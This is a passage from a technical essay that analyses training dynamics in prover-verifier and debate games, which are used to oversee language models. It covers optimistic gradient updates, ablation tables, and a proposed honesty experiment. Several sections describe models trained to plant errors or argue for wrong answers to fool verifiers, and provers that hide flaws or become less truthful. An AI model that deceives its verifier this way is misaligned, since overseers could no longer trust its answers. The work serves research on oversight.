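Juneja and colleagues used optimistic updates in the game from the first section, where a generator plants errors in solution steps and a checker labels each step. Both models started from Llama-3.1-8B, and the problems came from MATH, a set of competition problems with worked solutions. A rule-based program decided which steps were correct by comparing their algebra, numbers and units with the original.

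Both players trained with PPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, using a batch size of four and two passes over each batch. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus each had a weight of 0.01. To test a checker, Juneja and colleagues let it supervise a separate solver, which could sample each step up to five times. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of GPT-OSS-20B as the solver. ReST-MCTS is a checker trained on data from a tree search, without an adversary. In the last row, the solver judges its own work.

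| Checker | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.0 | 73.0 | 90.0 | 85.2 |
| Without entropy bonus | 86.4 | 69.4 | 85.5 | 80.9 |
| Without optimistic steps | 84.6 | 67.9 | 83.7 | 79.2 |
| Without either | 83.6 | 67.2 | 82.8 | 78.4 |
| ReST-MCTS | 91.0 | 68.3 | 84.7 | – |
| Solver as its own judge | 85.2 | 68.0 | 83.9 | – |

The overall figures are about half a point above the simple averages of the three columns. Removing the optimistic steps lowered the score by 6.0 points. Without them, the adversarially trained checker did worse than ReST-MCTS on all three benchmarks and no better than the solver judging itself. The case for adversarial training in this experiment therefore depends on whatever the optimistic steps did.

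The method's overall lead is also smaller than reported. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 points over ReST-MCTS across four solvers and five benchmarks, but plain averages of their published scores give a gain of 2.3. With Gemma-3-27B as the solver, they list ReST-MCTS's average as 72.6, but its five scores average 79.9.

### Whether the gain came from cancelling rotation

On MATH500, the full method leads the version without optimism by 6.4 points. With 500 questions, that is about three standard errors, so the choice of test questions probably doesn't explain the gap. Differences between training runs could, however, and Juneja and colleagues report neither repeated seeds nor error bars.

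They also don't name the optimizer that replaced the optimistic one. If the full method passed the optimistic combination to Adam, noise from the tiny batches would have shortened its steps by a factor of about 2.2, as calculated earlier. In that case, the ablation might have compared two learning rates. A plain run at half the learning rate would test this.

Optimistic steps added 6.0 points with the entropy bonus and 2.5 without it. If they helped by cancelling rotation, they should have added more without the bonus, because entropy damps rotation. With one run per version, this pattern could also be due to chance.

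The update schedule also differs from the theorem's, which covers simultaneous steps, because the players alternated in blocks of five. On xy, a player's gradient doesn't change while its opponent is frozen, so only the first step of each block includes an extrapolation correction, using a stored gradient from before the opponent's last five steps. This correction multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by about 1 − 5η² per round, the same contraction per gradient as when the players alternate single steps. If the code clears the stored gradient between blocks, there is no correction.

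One can also ask how much circling the run would have needed for the correction to matter. Suppose each player takes T steps on xy under this schedule and the pair completes n laps. The correction then multiplies the distance by about

exp(−4π²n²/T)

Training lasted 5,000 steps. If the players shared them equally, T is 2,500 and the pair would circle about seven times before the correction halved the distance. The generator would then return to its old errors roughly every 700 steps. Juneja and colleagues' example of the generator's development instead shows steady progress. On a problem about a die, the generator miscounted the odd faces at step 500, misread the rule at step 1,000, and averaged two probabilities without weighting them at step 3,000. One example can't rule out cycles on other problems, but saved copies of the generator and checker could show whether any occurred.

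### From concave rewards to a monotone game

Juneja and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes that F is strongly monotone. As the first section explained, regularizing each player's reward doesn't guarantee this when a game is not zero-sum, and their own rewards are an example. In the toy game with two kinds of error, the checker catches an error with probability ½ + 2xy. If the generator always plants an error, its expected reward is one minus the catch probability, and the checker's is twice the catch probability minus one. Apart from constants, the losses are 2xy and −4xy, so F = (2y, −4x). The symmetric part S of F's Jacobian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so strong monotonicity requires each player's regularization to add curvature above 1. With a combined weight of 0.02, the KL penalty and entropy bonus add only 0.08 at the centre.

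In this reduced game, doubling the generator's whole loss, including its penalties, fixes the problem. The generator's best replies stay the same, and F becomes (4y, −4x) before regularization. The interaction is now antisymmetric, so any regularization makes F strongly monotone. But in the full game, the generator can also leave a step correct. Its reward is then −1 whatever the checker does, while the checker's reward still depends on its label, so no rescaling of the generator's loss makes the interaction antisymmetric.

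Even where F is strongly monotone, the theorem gives no reason to prefer optimistic updates to plain simultaneous ones. The proof requires a step size of at most μ/L², and plain simultaneous steps also converge linearly at that size, because each one multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most 1 − 2ημ + η²L². Juneja and colleagues note that they don't claim to find the Nash equilibrium in practice.

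### Provers and verifiers trained in rounds

Other prover-verifier projects train one model at a time for a whole round. Kirchner and colleagues did so in 2024 with several rounds of reinforcement learning. Hammond and Adam-Day report in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) that the helpful prover became more accurate over training and the verifier harder to fool. However, Kim and Lee note that the resulting prover solved 60 percent of grade-school mathematics problems, while a model trained only for correctness solved 80 percent.

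Kim and Lee tried to avoid this drawback by leaving the answer to a fixed solver. Their 7-billion-parameter translator has two roles. In the faithful role, it rewrites the solver's solution without changing the answer, and in the sneaky role, it argues for a wrong answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. At the start of every round, each model returns to its original weights, and the translator trains against the previous round's verifier. The new verifier then trains on translator outputs from all rounds so far.

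The faithful translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8 percent of test cases, so the system scored 56.9 percent, compared with 57.0 for the solver alone and 22.3 for a prover trained in the older way. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had improved. Kim and Lee describe the training as stable, but they show only two rounds, which is too few to reveal a repeating cycle.

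The opponent is frozen within a round, so there is no rotation there, but the players can still cycle between rounds. In the toy game, the generator plants whichever error the last checker ignored, the next checker looks for that error, and the generator switches back. Training on old outputs doesn't necessarily break this cycle. Kim and Lee give round i a weight proportional to 2ⁱ, so the newest round outweighs all earlier ones combined, and a checker that could look for only one kind of error would always follow the newest generator. Old outputs help only if the verifier can learn to catch several kinds of error at once.

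Optimistic gradient can't carry over from one round to the next, because each round starts from the same weights. The closest counterpart is a change to the data mixture. In online learning, an optimistic player responds to the sum of all past losses plus a prediction of the next one, usually a copy of the last. For a verifier, this means training on data from all past rounds and counting the newest round twice as much as each earlier one.

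Hammond and Adam-Day also retrained their language models from scratch in each round, using all earlier conversations. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which had to decide whether a short program met its specification. After eight rounds, the two best protocols had raised accuracy by around 11 percent over a verifier trained alone. Some verifiers rejected too many programs, because training only on conversations in which the verifier had guessed correctly made an initially low acceptance rate even lower. Replacing a share of the guesses with the true label greatly reduced the problem. The acceptance rate drifted in one direction because of how the training data was selected, so a correction for rotation would not have fixed it.

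### Equilibrium in prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, a prover breaks a claim into subclaims and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then chooses which subclaim to debate next, and the process repeats until the subclaims are simple enough to check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) designed this protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* so that a dishonest prover can't win by hiding a flaw where neither side can find it. They define a debate protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. This definition doesn't address whether training reaches an equilibrium.

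They use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower gives its best reply. The prover leads because their construction of a good estimator works only once the prover is fixed. Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier lead in their own protocols.

In training, the usual way to approximate a follower is to give it a higher learning rate. This reduces rotation, but the difference may have to be very large. In the penalised game with μ = 0.1, suppose the follower learns τ times as fast as the leader. In the continuous flow, the circling stops only when

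μ²(τ − 1)² ≥ 4τ

which requires τ to be at least about 402. With τ = 5, circling stops only if μ is at least 1.12.

Hammond and Adam-Day also describe an update in which the leader accounts for how its move will change the follower's reply. The exact version needs the inverse of the follower's curvature matrix, which takes too much computation for large networks. Replacing that inverse with a step size gives LOLA. In a zero-sum game, this is the symplectic correction applied to one player, and on xy it has the same effect as damping that player alone. Hammond and Adam-Day's experiments used none of these updates.

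Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long reading passages. Both started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct but had separate weights. Larger commercial models checked the final subclaims by majority vote, and the estimator trained in every iteration to make its probabilities match these verdicts. The prover trained only in every fifth iteration, using GRPO with a KL penalty, so it received about 20 updates in 100 iterations.

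Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60 percent with no clear trend. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model remained almost flat. In an example from a 3-billion-parameter run, the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, and the prover's subclaims had little to do with the original claim. An 8-billion-parameter run of 120 iterations took four days and didn't solve the problem.

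Guan and Hou describe the outcome as degenerate strategies, but the flat KL divergence indicates that the prover had barely left its starting policy, so it could not have been circling. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training, and list small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards as other likely contributors. A corrected update would have helped little, because it extrapolates from changes in the gradient, which was mostly noise. They plan to make the verdicts reliable and train the estimator separately before training the two players together.

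UK AISI, a British government institute for AI security, sketched the safety argument that a developer could make after debate training. The argument's first key claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. The evidence for local convergence is partly that further training brings diminishing returns, but this is weak evidence because the rewards of a circling pair can also level off. The institute also suggests freezing the prover and training the estimator further, which is more useful here because it is half of the direct check for an equilibrium described earlier.

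Some debate theory also guarantees only average behaviour. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AI safety by debate via regret minimization*, showed how two debaters with powerful search can approach a form of equilibrium even with an enormous number of possible arguments. The guarantee applies to the distribution of everything they played during the run, not to their final policies.

### Rotation in different training set-ups

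Training a single prover against a frozen judge produces no rotation, because J is the matrix of second derivatives of one loss, which is symmetric and so has real eigenvalues. Rescaling each coordinate by a fixed positive number, as Adam approximately does, keeps the eigenvalues real.

When one network plays both solver and critic, rotation depends on how the two roles interact in the shared weights. Let f(u, v) be the solver's loss when the solver uses weights u and the critic uses weights v. Training keeps both equal to w and follows ∇ᵤf − ∇ᵥf. If M is the matrix of mixed second derivatives, with a row for each entry of u and a column for each entry of v, the Jacobian of this update is

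(∇²ᵤf − ∇²ᵥf) + (M − Mᵀ)

The first bracket is symmetric and the second is antisymmetric, so rotation can come only from M − Mᵀ. If both roles use a single shared parameter and f = uv, the two gradients cancel and the parameter doesn't move. If the solver uses the first parameter and the critic the second, f = u₁v₂ gives the game xy again. In a symmetric game, where swapping the players reverses the payoff, M is antisymmetric, so M − Mᵀ = 2M.

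Kenton and colleagues' debate training uses this one-network setup, with a frozen judge. How strongly the training rotates depends on how far solving and criticising use different weights, which nobody can tell from the rules of the debate.

Whether training two networks circles can depend on whether the second player sees what the first one wrote. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write difficult prompts and another to answer them safely and helpfully. They point out that if the second model's policy is a table with a separate entry for every prompt, its best answer to a prompt doesn't depend on how often the first model sends it. At the equilibrium, a small change in the first model's policy therefore leaves the second model's gradient at zero. This makes one off-diagonal block of J zero, so the eigenvalues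 come from each player's own curvature and there is no rotation near the equilibrium.

The same argument applies to a verifier that reads a finished solution and to a critic that replies to one. Rotation can return because networks share weights across texts. A small verifier that gets better at spotting arithmetic slips may get worse at spotting logical gaps, as in the toy game. Rotation is therefore more likely when the verifier has little capacity for the variety of errors it faces.

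Debaters who write at the same time can rotate even with separate table entries, because neither sees the other's choice. Hammond and Adam-Day list simultaneous messages as a variant they did not test. A developer might choose simultaneous final statements to stop one side from always having the last word, but this could introduce rotation that a sequential debate didn't have.

Paulus and colleagues also found that training worked better when the texts came from moving averages of both models rather than the current ones. Without averaging, the second model was clearly less safe. On xy, training against a lagging average of the opponent delays the gradient and pushes the pair outwards, as momentum does. If rotation had been the main difficulty, averaging should have made it worse, so its benefit suggests that it smoothed out noise or abrupt changes. Nash Prox instead uses a moving average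 as the reference for a penalty that damps rotation.

| Set-up | Possible source of rotation |
|---|---|
| One prover, frozen judge | None |
| Solver and critic in one network, frozen judge | M − Mᵀ, the antisymmetric part of the interaction |
| Two networks, the second sees the first one's text | Weights shared across different texts |
| Two networks writing at the same time | The game itself, even without shared weights |
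| One model trained per round, then reset | None within a round, but best replies can cycle between rounds |

### Debaters that settle on a wrong answer

Training can converge without making the debaters honest. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a learning problem in which the debaters don't know in advance which arguments the judge will find decisive.

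In one example, a proposer answers a yes-or-no question and supports its answer with one of two arguments. With the first argument, the judge announces the true answer whatever the responder says, and with the second, the judge repeats the responder's reply. The proposer keeps its answer and argument until it loses, then tries another combination.

Suppose the responder always repeats the proposer's answer. If the proposer begins with the wrong answer and the weak argument, which happens a quarter of the time, it wins every round, so it never changes and play stays on the wrong answer. Lechner and colleagues show that this responder is still optimal when judged by its worst-case number of losses, because every responder can lose every round. Judging responders by regret instead, which counts only avoidable losses, leads to one that always contradicts the proposer. The expected number of wrong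 answers then falls from at least a quarter of all rounds to at most 1.5 in total.

In another of their examples, even debaters with the better objective can be wrong in half of all rounds, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. No correction for rotation would fix either failure. An experiment on corrected updates should therefore check whether the final answers are true, as well as whether training converges.

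### An experiment to test a correction

A suitable game would have a prover that solves mathematics problems and is rewarded with the verifier's score, and a smaller verifier that trains on known answers. Kim and Lee's model sizes are reasonable, with 7 billion parameters for the translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier. Both players should keep their weights throughout and update at the same time. The labels must be reliable, because Lechner and colleagues show that a few wrong verdicts can cause disproportionately many mistakes.

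A plain run should come first, to check whether the game rotates, using the grid of saved models and the freezing test. The run must also include enough laps for a correction to matter. On xy with simultaneous steps, optimistic gradient needs about 0.19√T laps to halve the distance in T updates, or six laps for 1,000 updates. If the pair completes only one or two laps, the experiment should move to a game that rotates faster. The batches must also be large enough for successive gradients to agree.

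The main experiment would then compare three versions, each with the same number of generated texts and the same number of tuning trials:

- **Plain:** both players use the current opponent. Tuning covers the learning rate, momentum, KL penalty and entropy bonus.
- **Optimistic:** the prover trains on extrapolated verifier scores, and the verifier extrapolates its gradient from the prover's previous and current texts.
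- **Delayed:** the prover trains on the previous verifier's scores, and the verifier trains on the prover's previous texts.

The delayed version tests whether rotation is the obstacle, because it applies the correction with the opposite sign. On xy with small steps, one update multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by about 1 + 3η² in the delayed version, 1 + η² in the plain one and 1 − η² in the optimistic one. If rotation is the obstacle, the delayed version should do worst and the optimistic version best. If the optimistic version does best but the delayed one matches the plain one, the gain probably comes from something else.

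The main outcome would be the prover's honesty at the final checkpoint, with no selection among checkpoints. Before training, one would set aside problems that the starting model solves in at least seven of eight attempts. After training, the prover would answer these problems alone, and its error rate would be the measure. Since the starting model could solve them, errors would show that training had made the prover less truthful or less capable. Asking again without the verifier's score at stake would help distinguish the two. With 1,000 problems and an error rate of 5 percent, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points.

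A second measure would be how much better a new opponent does than the old one against each final model, after training for a fixed number of steps. These differences and the grid of saved models would show whether the optimistic version had reduced the circling.

Eight seeds per version would give about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between versions of 1.5 times the standard deviation across runs. Juneja and colleagues report 72 GPU-hours for their training run, so 24 such runs would take about 1,700 GPU-hours, not counting tuning. If the circling shrinks and the prover becomes more honest, the correction is worth using in games of this kind, but if honesty doesn't change, it would be better to work on the judge or the rules of the game.
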